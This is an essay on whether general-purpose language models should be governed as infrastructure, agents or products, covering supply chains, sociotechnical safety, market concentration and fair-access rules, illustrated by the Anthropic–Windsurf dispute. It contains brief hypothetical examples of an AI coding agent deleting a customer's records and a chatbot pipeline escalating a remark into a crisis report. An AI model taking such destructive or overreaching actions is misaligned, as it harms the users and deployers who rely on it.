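# Governing Large Language Models as Infrastructure or as Agents

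## How a general-purpose model becomes part of a sociotechnical system

A large language model is a statistical model that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software then picks tokens one after another, and the result may be an essay, a working computer program or a command to other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. A model that can do tasks as different as explaining a blood test and repairing a payroll program is usually called a general-purpose model. Because of this range, many other companies build on an existing model instead of training their own.

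Lawmakers and scholars disagree about how to govern general-purpose models. Some see them as shared infrastructure that many businesses come to depend on, like a power grid. Others focus on products in which a model plans and acts with little human direction, and ask what law should apply to agents. Still others would leave the model mostly alone and regulate the products and settings in which people encounter it. Much of the disagreement concerns the many things that come between a trained model and the person using it.

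In a hypothetical case, a developer trains one model and three companies pay to use it. The first runs a symptom-advice service that tells people whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The second sells a coding agent that takes a programmer's written request, edits the files and runs the result. The third runs a companion app where users hold long conversations with a fictional character, often late at night and often about their private lives.

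### From trained model to product

The developer first pretrains the model by gathering a very large body of text, and increasingly images and other material, and adjusting the model's parameters (billions of numbers, or "weights") so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The developer then freezes the weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that such a base model does not keep learning while people use it.

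Few products run on the raw model. The developer next fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of data, either instructions paired with good answers or human judgments about which answers are better. Lin points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not the removable filter over a neutral core that people often imagine. If the developer fine-tunes for agreeableness, the symptom service, the coding agent and the companion app all get a more agreeable model, whether or not that suits their purpose.

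Customers sometimes fine-tune the model too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and computing power and the customer supplies specialised data and expertise. The symptom-advice company, for example, might contribute records of calls to a nurses' helpline. The resulting model has two makers, which is a difficulty for legislators who want to name only one.

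Even then there is no product. The European Union's AI Act draws a line here: models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", and become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In practice the deployer adds much more than an interface. It writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that reaches the model ahead of anything the user types. It may connect a retrieval program that looks up documents and pastes them into the model's input, tools through which the model can act, a store of past conversations, and filters that block some questions and answers. In the invented case the three systems might come out like this:

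| | Symptom-advice service | Coding agent | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Ask about warning signs; give no diagnosis | Finish the task; run the tests first | Stay in character; be warm |
| Tools | Clinical guidelines, appointment booking | File editing, command line, the customer's servers | Few or none |
| Memory between sessions | A short medical history | Project files and notes | Months of private conversation |
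| What follows an output | A person decides whether to seek care | The software changes, perhaps with nobody watching | The user feels something and writes back |

On memory, Lin distinguishes between information in the model's weights, in the current input and in outside storage. When the companion app mentions a user's divorce from last spring, software has copied that fact from a database into the input, and the weights have not changed. A regulator who wants the record deleted would go first to whoever runs that database.

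Tools make a larger difference. In ordinary chat the model's output goes to a person, but in the coding agent, software runs it as a command and adds the result to the next input, so the model's predictions steer a series of actions. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Testing only the model alone will therefore miss part of what the finished system can do.

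### Who controls each step, and what each party can see

Researchers call the organisations involved in building and using AI the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat it as a network, and place one organisation "upstream" of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Chip makers and data-labelling firms are far upstream, followed by cloud companies and model developers, then application builders and finally users. Starting from 36 model developers, Cen and colleagues ran automated searches of public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations.

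That number is uncertain, because private deals leave no public record and more than half the organisations drop out once Cen and colleagues remove those that appear in fewer than three entries. But the map does show a more complex system than goods moving from factory to shop. User data flows back upstream to improve models, and one company may hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot.

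In the invented case, several parties can all affect a single answer. The developer chooses the training data, sets the weights, writes the terms of use and can replace the model with a new version. A cloud company may host the model without writing any of its instructions. Each deployer decides what its product is for, which tools and safeguards it has, and whom it reaches. Users supply questions and perhaps some preferences.

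Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can typically see and control only the components it manages. The developer may not know whether a nurse checks the model's symptom advice, or whether a companion-app user is fourteen. The deployer knows these things or could find out, but has little idea what went into the training data, and the user sees only a text box.

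Developers' public disclosures do not fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, and these changes may account for some of the fall. More important here, companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release and with what effects.

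More disclosure would solve only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes some of the ignorance to commercial confidentiality, and disclosure rules could help with that. But a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when different companies' components are used together, so there is nothing to disclose beforehand.

Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical example in which an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies all of this material as a mental-health crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic response, and the company ends up with a formal report, though the employee may only have had a bad afternoon. An auditor who examined only the language model would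 find that it replied suitably to its input, while one who examined only the finished product would notice the overreaction but might struggle to locate its source.

Agentic systems add to the difficulty because the model may choose its tools during the task. The coding agent might call different outside services for different jobs, so the chain of suppliers would also vary.

Open-weight models give downstream users some control, but they do not make the whole system visible. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer put political censorship partly into the weights and partly into filters around its official app. Outsiders downloaded the weights and fine-tuned or edited them to reduce the refusals. The developer of a closed model can prevent such changes, whether helpful or harmful. But a deployer can still run an open-weight model with instructions and filters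 that outsiders cannot inspect.

Organisations that deploy a model but cannot change its weights still have considerable control over how it is used. In *AI as a constituted system*, Nabben (2024) followed the engineering firm BlockScience as it connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to its internal archive. The firm chose which documents to include and excluded sensitive data. It required human review before anyone shared an output, held weekly technical meetings and kept the option of switching the system off. Nabben concludes that organisations can hold such systems accountable within clear boundaries. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, since the trial was small and internal, involved no client work, and was observed by someone who also did contract work for the firm. Accountability would be harder to maintain for a companion app with a million public users.

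A deployer's power also depends on whether it can switch to another model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that a company which builds its product around one model's peculiarities may find it costly to switch. Large business customers can influence their suppliers, but a small symptom-advice company probably has to accept the model it gets.

### The sociotechnical idea

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. In the symptom-advice service, for example, whether a person with chest pain reaches hospital depends on the model, the wording of the question, the company's rule for urgent cases, the person's trust in the answer and the availability of an ambulance.

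The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recounts how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at London's Tavistock Institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire in 1949 and found men working in an unusual way in a new seam, the Haighmoor. Mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work into single tasks, one to a man, coordinated by supervisors. In the Haighmoor, better roof control had made "shortwall" working possible, and the men had organised themselves into small groups that exchanged roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Trist recalled low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there, and the reverse in the rest of the pit.

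Trist and Bamforth published the institute's first mining study in 1951. In *Socio-technical approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace the practice of treating each production unit as a sociotechnical system to this study. They continued the practice in the pits of North West Durham. The Haighmoor case is weak as an experiment because the mining technique and the organisation of work changed together. Its more lasting lesson is that managers were wrong to assume the machinery dictated how work was organised, since the miners found another arrangement.

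Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, turned this way of thinking into a theory of accidents. Her 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argued that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of components and cannot be found in any one of them. An inspector can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it will do what its specification requires, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant. In one chemical reactor, for instance, safety depended on the control software opening the water valve before the catalyst valve.

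Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Somebody has to identify the constraints that keep a system safe, and people at several levels (legislators, regulators, managers, engineers, operators) have to enforce them. Instructions travel down this control structure, and information about what is happening travels back up. An accident means the structure failed to enforce a constraint, even if every component worked.

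Suppose the constraint on the symptom-advice service is that it must not tell anyone with signs of a heart attack that they can wait. Whether the service meets this constraint depends on the developer's training of the model, the deployer's instructions, a rule that passes urgent cases to a nurse, and a health regulator's inspections. If the deployer never learns what happened to people after they closed the app, the upward flow of information is missing, and no test of the model would reveal that.

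The theory needs some adapting to fit language models. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and the behaviour is unsafe in its setting. That describes conventional control software well, but developers of language models do not specify behaviour line by line, so it is often unclear which behaviour counts as intended. Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability still leaves a place for testing components, because whoever is responsible for the whole system also wants to know which parts are unreliable.

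In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, the best-known sociotechnical critique of machine learning, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) examined attempts to make algorithms fair by adjusting their inputs and outputs. Their main example was software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A designer can guarantee some statistical balance in the scores, but a judge decides who goes to jail and may follow the scores only some of the time. They argue that fairness is therefore a property of the whole court system. They also describe five "traps" that designers can fall into when they ignore the social setting.

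One of them, the portability trap, applies directly to general-purpose models. It means assuming that a solution designed for one social context will work in another. How the invented model should answer "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" depends on where it is deployed. On the symptom-advice service, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets needs a clear threshold and an emergency number. A programmer using the coding agent to write a dosage check for a pharmacy needs an exact figure from a verifiable source. On the companion app, the question may come from someone who has spent the evening saying they have little to live for, and a plain threshold could be the worst possible reply.

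No single answer is safe in every setting. Advice to see a doctor today, for example, is sound only where a person can see one that day. A developer could train the model to pay attention to differences between settings, and the deployer could describe the setting in its instructions, but both would then be restoring context that was removed to make the model portable. Selbst and colleagues add that this portability trap also occurs within a single field, for example between one court's jurisdiction and another's.

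Selbst and colleagues wrote about narrow predictive tools before anyone marketed general-purpose models, so applying their argument to such models extends it. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) make a similar extension in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, where they argue that technical design and social context together determine how agentic systems behave. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much each contributes, which a legislator needs to know when deciding where to intervene.

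### What a rule can attach to

Engineers have their own ways of dividing up the supply chain. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) uses data, models, programs and infrastructure. For legal purposes a slightly different list is more useful, because legislators also regulate purposes and companies. A rule can attach to any of five things:

- Data: what a developer may train on, or what a deployer may keep. Such a rule could require consent before anyone uses the helpline records, or limit how long the companion app stores conversations.
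- The model: a duty that begins when a model passes some threshold of training compute or performs in a certain way on a test. The developer bears it once, whichever of the three products the model ends up in.
- The system: the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. A legislator could require the coding agent to obtain approval before it deletes a database.
- The use: the purpose or setting. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists among the AI Act's high-risk systems those that assess whether a person can receive a certain medical treatment, job or loan. A company can bring an unchanged piece of software under such a rule by putting it to a new purpose.
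- The company: a duty that depends on size or research spending, and can therefore reach models that the company has never released.

The distinction between models and systems matters because money and liability depend on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that frameworks such as the AI Act seek to assign separate obligations to model providers and system providers, although the definitions of both remain unsettled. Modification complicates this further because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the AI Act and takes on a provider's duties.

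*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to resolve this with a register of who controls each layer of a system, from the computing hardware to the activity logs. Whoever controls a layer would be liable for its failures, and a deployer would not be liable for weights it cannot change merely because a contract names it as the system's owner. This seems fair when a failure can be traced to one layer. It is harder to apply to the mental-health chatbot, where the problem came from the way several layers combined and the register would list a different company for each.

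Infrastructure, agent and product are classifications, not further items on the list. Each brings a body of legal ideas, including some idea of what went wrong in a failure and who should have prevented it. Suppose the developer replaces the hypothetical model overnight with a new version. By morning the symptom service is falsely reassuring users about chest pain, the coding agent has deleted a customer's records and the companion app's characters have become cold towards its users.

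A lawyer who regards the model as infrastructure will ask whether the developer owed its customers notice, continuity and equal treatment. One who regards the coding agent as an agent in some legal sense will ask who authorized it to delete records and who was supposed to supervise it. One who regards each service as a product will ask whether it was defective for its intended purpose and which company counts as its manufacturer. These views lead to different duties on the same facts, and the company most likely to pay also differs.

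Legislators can apply more than one classification without creating a new legal category for each. The European Commission holds that AI agents are not a separate category under the AI Act and that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. Courts have begun to face the question after something has gone wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as Lin recounts, a tribunal held an airline liable as the deployer of a chatbot that gave false information, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* presents *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how existing law applies to the conduct of models and agents. That case concerns a company that also develops the model.

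## What makes something infrastructure, and whether language models qualify

A lawyer who wants to hold a developer to duties of notice, continuity and equal treatment first has to show that its model is infrastructure in a relevant sense. The word has at least three uses in debates about AI. Some people mean the chips, the data centres and the cloud services that rent them out. Others mean the trained model, because thousands of products share it as an input. Still others mean the very large datasets on which developers train models.

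*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into layers: hardware, cloud computing, models (with data as a sublayer) and applications. These layers are easy to confuse, but market power differs between them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market, according to Ali in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*. Ali compares their position to that of American railroads, which controlled 90% of coal transport when legislators began to regulate their prices.

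The claim that language models are infrastructure needs its own argument, separate from the claim that data centres are, which few people would deny. Video games also run in data centres, and nobody concludes that video games are infrastructure.

### Three tests

The economic test comes from the legal scholar Brett Frischmann. In *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, Frischmann (2005) defines infrastructure by what people do with a resource, and sets three conditions:

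- Shareability: many people can use the resource without using it up.
- Derived value: society wants it mainly because people make other things with it.
- Generality: it can serve as an input to a wide range of goods and services. These include private goods such as food, public goods such as basic research, and "nonmarket" goods such as democratic debate, which nobody buys.

Roads, lakes, ideas and the internet all qualify as infrastructure. A resource can qualify even if one person's use sometimes interferes with another's. For example, an extra driver slows other drivers a lot at rush hour but not at three in the morning. Frischmann calls such resources "partially (non)rival". Benkler, reviewing Frischmann's later book on the subject, finds the label confusing and would instead say that they are not scarce over a substantial range of use.

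Passing this test does not create a right of access. Where an infrastructure is used to produce only private goods, Frischmann expects competition among the businesses that use it to show how much of it society wants. The argument for open access is stronger where it is used to produce public or nonmarket goods, because users cannot capture all the benefit they create and so will not pay what access is worth to society.

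Sociologists start from practice. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, ask when something is infrastructure, and for whom. A cook treats the water system as part of making dinner, but to a plumber it is the job. They give eight features:

- It sits inside other structures and technologies.
- It supports tasks without anyone having to reassemble it each time, which they call transparency.
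- It reaches beyond a single event or site.
- People learn to take it for granted as they join a community.
- It shapes that community's habits, and they shape it.
- It embodies standards.
- It builds on what is already there, as optical fibre follows old railway lines.
- It becomes visible when it breaks down.

Star and Ruhleder studied software built for some 1,400 biologists who worked on a small worm. Most interviewees liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many turned to the early World Wide Web instead, so the software failed to become infrastructure even though it was good and had many intended users. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on this work for a shorter set of criteria aimed at AI. Under these criteria, a system becomes infrastructural when others organise their practices around it, when taking part depends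 on access to it, and when replacing it would cause serious disruption.

The legal test belongs to the American law of public utilities. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, explains that lawmakers decided which businesses to include by family resemblance, without a checklist. The family was large. It took in railways, telephones and banks, but also grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Its members tend to be inputs to many other activities. They also tend to be services, which customers cannot trade among themselves as they can goods, and this gives the provider power over them. And usually at least one of four things limits competition:

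- natural monopoly or oligopoly, where one or a few firms can efficiently serve the whole demand;
- network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it;
- functional monopoly, where a provider has an effective monopoly over some users, for instance because switching would cost them too much;
- horizontal interconnection, where firms in the same layer have to connect to one another, as postal services do across borders.

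Statutes on critical infrastructure ask something else again, namely how much damage a failure would do.

### Closed, open-weight and in-house models

The tests give different results for a closed model sold by subscription, an open-weight model, and a general-purpose model that a bank trains and restricts to its own staff.

| | Frischmann | Star and Ruhleder | Sitaraman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Probably passes | Yes for some customers, no for others | Close resemblance, if competition is limited |
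| Open-weight model | Passes more easily | Only where people have built work around it | Weak resemblance |
| Bank's in-house model | Passes on potential only | Can pass fully, for the bank's staff | No resemblance |

A closed model's weights can be shared without taking anything from the original, but customers get only answers, and each answer occupies chips for a while. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) recounts that when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its capacity and the company paused new subscriptions. A hosted model can therefore become congested, like a road, and Frischmann's definition of infrastructure allows for that.

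Derived value is harder to establish. The coding agent plainly uses a model to make something else, while people use the companion app more for its own sake. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that programming makes up half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. However, OpenRouter's figures leave out the developers' own consumer products, where casual conversation is presumably more common. Language models probably meet this condition, but developers disclose little that would settle the question.

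For Star and Ruhleder, whether a language model is infrastructure depends on who is using it. A closed model is infrastructure for a software team that has connected it to its daily work, trained its new staff on it and changed its code review process, but only a tool for somebody who asks it for a recipe once a month. The team will notice its dependence when the service fails. Outages were frequent enough in spring 2026 that Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* counted them among the threats to Anthropic's lead. Even for the software team, the model is not very transparent in Star and Ruhleder's sense, because people keep rewording their instructions and checking the results.

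An open-weight model passes Frischmann's test more easily because users can copy the weights and adapt them to purposes the developer never considered. Being easy to copy also makes the model a poor example of a utility. Anyone can store and run the file, so it is more like a good than a service, and if one host raises its prices, customers can take the same model to another.

The bank's model has no customers, so it cannot be a utility. Frischmann's wording concerns what people could do with a resource, so the model formally meets his shareability and generality conditions, though outside demand for it is hypothetical. After a few years, however, the bank's branches might be unable to open an account without the model, and it would then be infrastructure to the clerks in the full sociological sense.

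Frischmann focuses on where a resource's value arises, Star and Ruhleder on who has come to depend on it, and Sitaraman on what a provider can do to its customers. Knowing that a model passes the economic test is of little help to a legislator worried about overcharging. A legislator worried about the bank's clerks would miss the problem by looking for a monopolist.

### Concentration, switching and substitutes

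How closely closed models resemble a utility therefore depends largely on how much competition they face. Surveys of business customers disagree about who leads. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on language models in 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI's share at about 56%, according to The Decoder. Neither source is disinterested, since Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures, whose surveys produced the first set of figures, has invested in Anthropic.

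In both sets of figures, three companies have most of the market. Their combined share is 88% in the first set and 89% in what Andreessen Horowitz's respondents expected for 2026. That is an oligopoly, although the ranking within it changes. By one count, OpenAI's share of business spending fell from half in 2023 to 27% in 2025.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* offers the simplest explanation for the evidence on switching, which is that companies rarely replace a supplier but often add one. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, which National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reproduces, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had come from another vendor, but this figure covers the customers of one fast-growing company, while Menlo's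 covers all teams. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, also found that 52% of businesses paying either Anthropic or OpenAI paid both.

None of this directly measures how hard it is to switch, since customers may stay because they are satisfied. Individuals seem to move freely between chat assistants. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active users used two or more, though the sample leaned towards people comfortable with technology.

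Buyers switch models quickly when switching is easy. A customer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one string of text. Zhang and colleagues followed the model versions sold there from February 2024 to October 2026. Among those in the top tenth for capability when they arrived, the median version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Rivals' newer versions took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none. Sales were still concentrated, with ten versions earning 88% of paid revenue in the median week.

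However, OpenRouter's customers are the most likely to leave. The data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to move more slowly. The pattern also varies by use, and in translation the leading versions lost no share.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, and inferred that closed developers keep their pricing power for important work. That inference is weak because the study compares models of different quality, so it does not show what would happen if one developer raised its price and nothing else changed.

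Free substitutes have come close to the best closed models. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of model ability at its release, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

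American companies already use the Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the adopters and attributed the trend to low cost, easy customisation and good performance, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They are advocates on this issue, but if they are right, a model can be hard to replace even if it was free to acquire.

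Oligopoly describes the present AI market better than natural monopoly does, because several developers on two continents stay near the frontier and some of them give their weights away. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote in 2024 that machine learning has natural-monopoly characteristics. Training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so a single firm might supply everyone most cheaply. Oligopoly still satisfies Sitaraman's test, however. So does functional monopoly, which may be the right description for a customer who has built deeply around one model.

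Narechania and Sitaraman also warned that open models might be an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition, and later evidence supports them better on this point. Around the release of Kimi K3, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by about 2% and 5%. Taboga cautions that other news moved markets on the same days. Still, the pattern fits Taboga's view that the large American companies draw protection from advantages outside the model, such as distribution, bundled products, serving capacity and customers' trust.

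A company that downloads Large 4 still needs many chips to run it, and may well rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Amazon also stands to earn money when people run Ergo on its machines. If open-weight models keep improving, cloud computing may be the strongest candidate for treatment as a utility.

### The case for looking at datasets

In *Public Utility for What?*, the law professor Julie Cohen (2026) argues that a focus on models and computing power misses the most important infrastructure. She builds on Star and Ruhleder's idea that people stop noticing how infrastructure steers them once they are used to it. Developers take much of their training data from the open web, including social platforms designed to hold attention and collect data about behaviour. This makes the training data a biased sample of human writing, which favours whatever spread well and contains a good deal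 of advertising and organised influence campaigning.

Cohen traces two familiar faults of language models to their training data. Models present invented information as fact, which Cohen calls "simulation", and they produce amoral or antisocial content, which Cohen calls "sociopathy". In Cohen's view, publishing the weights, fine-tuning the model or testing its outputs would not cure either fault, because none of these changes the data. Cohen expects a more powerful model trained on more of the same data to be worse.

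Utility regulation would not help much either. It handles who gets access and on what terms well, but by default it leaves inputs and design to the companies. A regional electricity grid, for example, may be a natural monopoly whether it uses coal or hydropower. That choice matters enormously to the public, and other bodies of law, especially environmental law, have had to address its effects. Cohen calls it a "significant category error" to treat questions about datasets as part of questions about model development.

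Cohen would make developers disclose where their data comes from and how they have structured it. The law would also restrict training on data about engagement patterns, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake activity, much as it removes hazardous chemicals from supply chains. Governments would refuse to buy systems that depend on such data.

Cohen seems to be right about utility law. If a model invents drug doses, giving people fair access to it does not correct the doses. The causal claim is less secure. Cohen infers the character of a model's outputs from the character of its training data, but there are other possible causes, including one that Cohen mentions, which is that developers train models to give confident-sounding answers. A model trained only on encyclopaedias would still have to produce something when a user asked about a topic that no encyclopaedia covers.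 Fine-tuning also matters, and two developers who start with similar web text can end up with quite different products. So there is a good case for regulating datasets, but not yet for treating them as the main cause of the problem.

Datasets also fit some of the tests better than others. Many activities depend on them without anyone noticing, which is close to Star and Ruhleder's idea of infrastructure. But they look very little like a utility, because the public reaches them only through models, and households and businesses don't buy them as a continuing service.

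### How far the electricity analogy goes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, foresees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" (quoted in Sitaraman). Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) uses the electricity comparison to argue for regulation. The analogy evidently appeals to people who disagree about most other things. It fairly describes how widely businesses might use models as an input, but critics can object that models change too fast and behave too inconsistently to resemble an electrical grid.

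Narechania and Sitaraman accept that the technology advances rapidly, but argue that the industry's basic organisation is fairly stable and that many of its harms are already identifiable. Their argument holds up well for chips and cloud computing, but only partly for models. The same few companies have stayed at the top since 2023, but their market shares have shifted a great deal, and Zhang and colleagues find that developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months. Power lines, by comparison, last for decades. A rule about a particular version would soon be obsolete, but a rule about a company or a continuing service could apply to many successive versions.

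Variability is a more serious objection to treating language models as infrastructure. Electricity is the same at the socket whichever power station produced it, so an appliance maker can design for a known voltage. Identical model weights do not guarantee identical service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models across competing hosts and found that the same model could differ sharply in quality, speed and availability. One host's version was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Higher-priced hosts were reliably faster, but not reliably better in quality.

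Some of this variation is a reason for regulation. Sitaraman counts poor service quality among the abuses that utility law is meant to prevent, and a regulator could require hosts to publish test results or to say when they have altered a model. But no regulator could set a standard answer to the paracetamol question as it sets a standard voltage. A model also composes the diagnosis or the program itself, whereas a grid only supplies the power people use. This is partly why other scholars prefer to see a model as an agent or a cultural technology.

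But electricity is only one of the industries Sitaraman groups together, and perhaps not the one most like language models. Banks judge their customers individually and broadcasters supply content, yet American law has applied public-utility principles to both.

Language models also differ from older infrastructure in their geographical reach. Bryson argues in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* that these companies and platforms are utilities, and that their reach is the only real novelty. Electricity and railways could have become transnational, but governments kept them national because they were clearly essential to security. A programmer in Ohio can send work to a model in California today and to one in Beijing tomorrow. The programmer therefore has more choice than any electricity customer, and a national regulator has less control over the supplier.

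## What fair-access rules for models would require

Even if a closed model resembles a utility, lawmakers must still choose which rules its developer should follow. American lawmakers applied different combinations of rules to railways, telephone companies and banks, and Narechania and Sitaraman propose adapting several of those rules to AI. They want legislators to write the rules in advance because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time, and because American courts have spent the past forty years narrowing many of the doctrines that such cases rely on.

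A dispute from 2025 between Anthropic and a startup called Windsurf is a useful test for most of these tools.

### A rival loses its model

Windsurf sold a coding agent whose default model was a version of Claude that Windsurf had fine-tuned. By April 2025 the company had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI had begun talks to buy it for about $3 billion (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026, *AI Neutrality*). In early May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end Windsurf's access to certain Claude models within five days.

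Anthropic's spokesperson explained that the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had another incentive because it sells its own coding agent, Claude Code.

Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. The OpenAI deal never closed, partly because of a separate worry about Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, a competitor, bought the rest. Windsurf later offered more than twenty models, with a default based on Claude. The cut-off did not destroy the company, but five days is very little time to replace the main component of a product.

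### The duty to serve

From at least the fourteenth century, English courts required innkeepers with a free bed to accept any traveller who could pay. A model developer under the same duty would have to accept any lawful customer at the posted price and keep serving them unless it had a good reason to stop. A regulator could check compliance by requiring developers to log refusals and terminations, with reasons, and by hearing complaints. Under this duty, Anthropic would have had to show that it really was short of capacity when it dropped Windsurf.

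A duty to serve is also hard to apply when capacity runs short. A full inn may turn people away, but an electricity company generally has to build for the demand it expects. Model developers sometimes run out of chips, so a regulator would have to either approve rationing rules or order companies to build data centres, and the power to order construction is a very large one to give an agency.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should guarantee people access because developers train their models on knowledge the public produced. It notes that the EU's AI Act contains no such guarantee. It also predicts that scarcity will get worse, and estimates that phones alone could generate 88 billion requests a second. That estimate assumes sixty requests a second from each of 1.47 billion users, which looks far too high, but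 somebody would still have to ration access if the service were scarce.

*Access to Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) observes that access to a technology tends to change from a privilege into a right once people without it cannot take a full part in society. This argument concerns citizens and does little for a company like Windsurf. A startup's claim is commercial and rests on its dependence on a supplier that also competes with it, which a narrower rule could address.

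### Non-discrimination

A non-discrimination rule lets a supplier decide what to sell but requires it to treat similar customers alike. Congress imposed such rules on railways in 1887 and on telephone companies in 1934. Ramzanali and Rajan adapt the 1934 wording into a draft statute for models, which would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in price, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and the choice of model version. The rule would cover a developer's treatment of its own products and of companies it has invested in. A developer could still charge more for faster service, but it could not charge customers for switching to another model or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with it. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

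Ramzanali and Rajan believe that this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. They are probably right, but Anthropic could have argued in its defence that a company its main rival is about to buy is not "similarly situated" to an independent one. The draft also forbids a developer to favour its own affiliates when computing power is scarce, but this clause would have helped Windsurf only if the freed capacity had gone to Claude Code or to a partner. The case would depend on internal records, which a regulator would need the power to demand.

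A complete cut-off is at least easy to see. A developer could instead make a rival's service slightly slower or worse, and the rival might blame its own software. To look for this, a regulator could send the same coding tasks through the rival's account and the developer's own, and compare the results. Speed is simple to measure. For quality, the number of runs needed through each account is roughly

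7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

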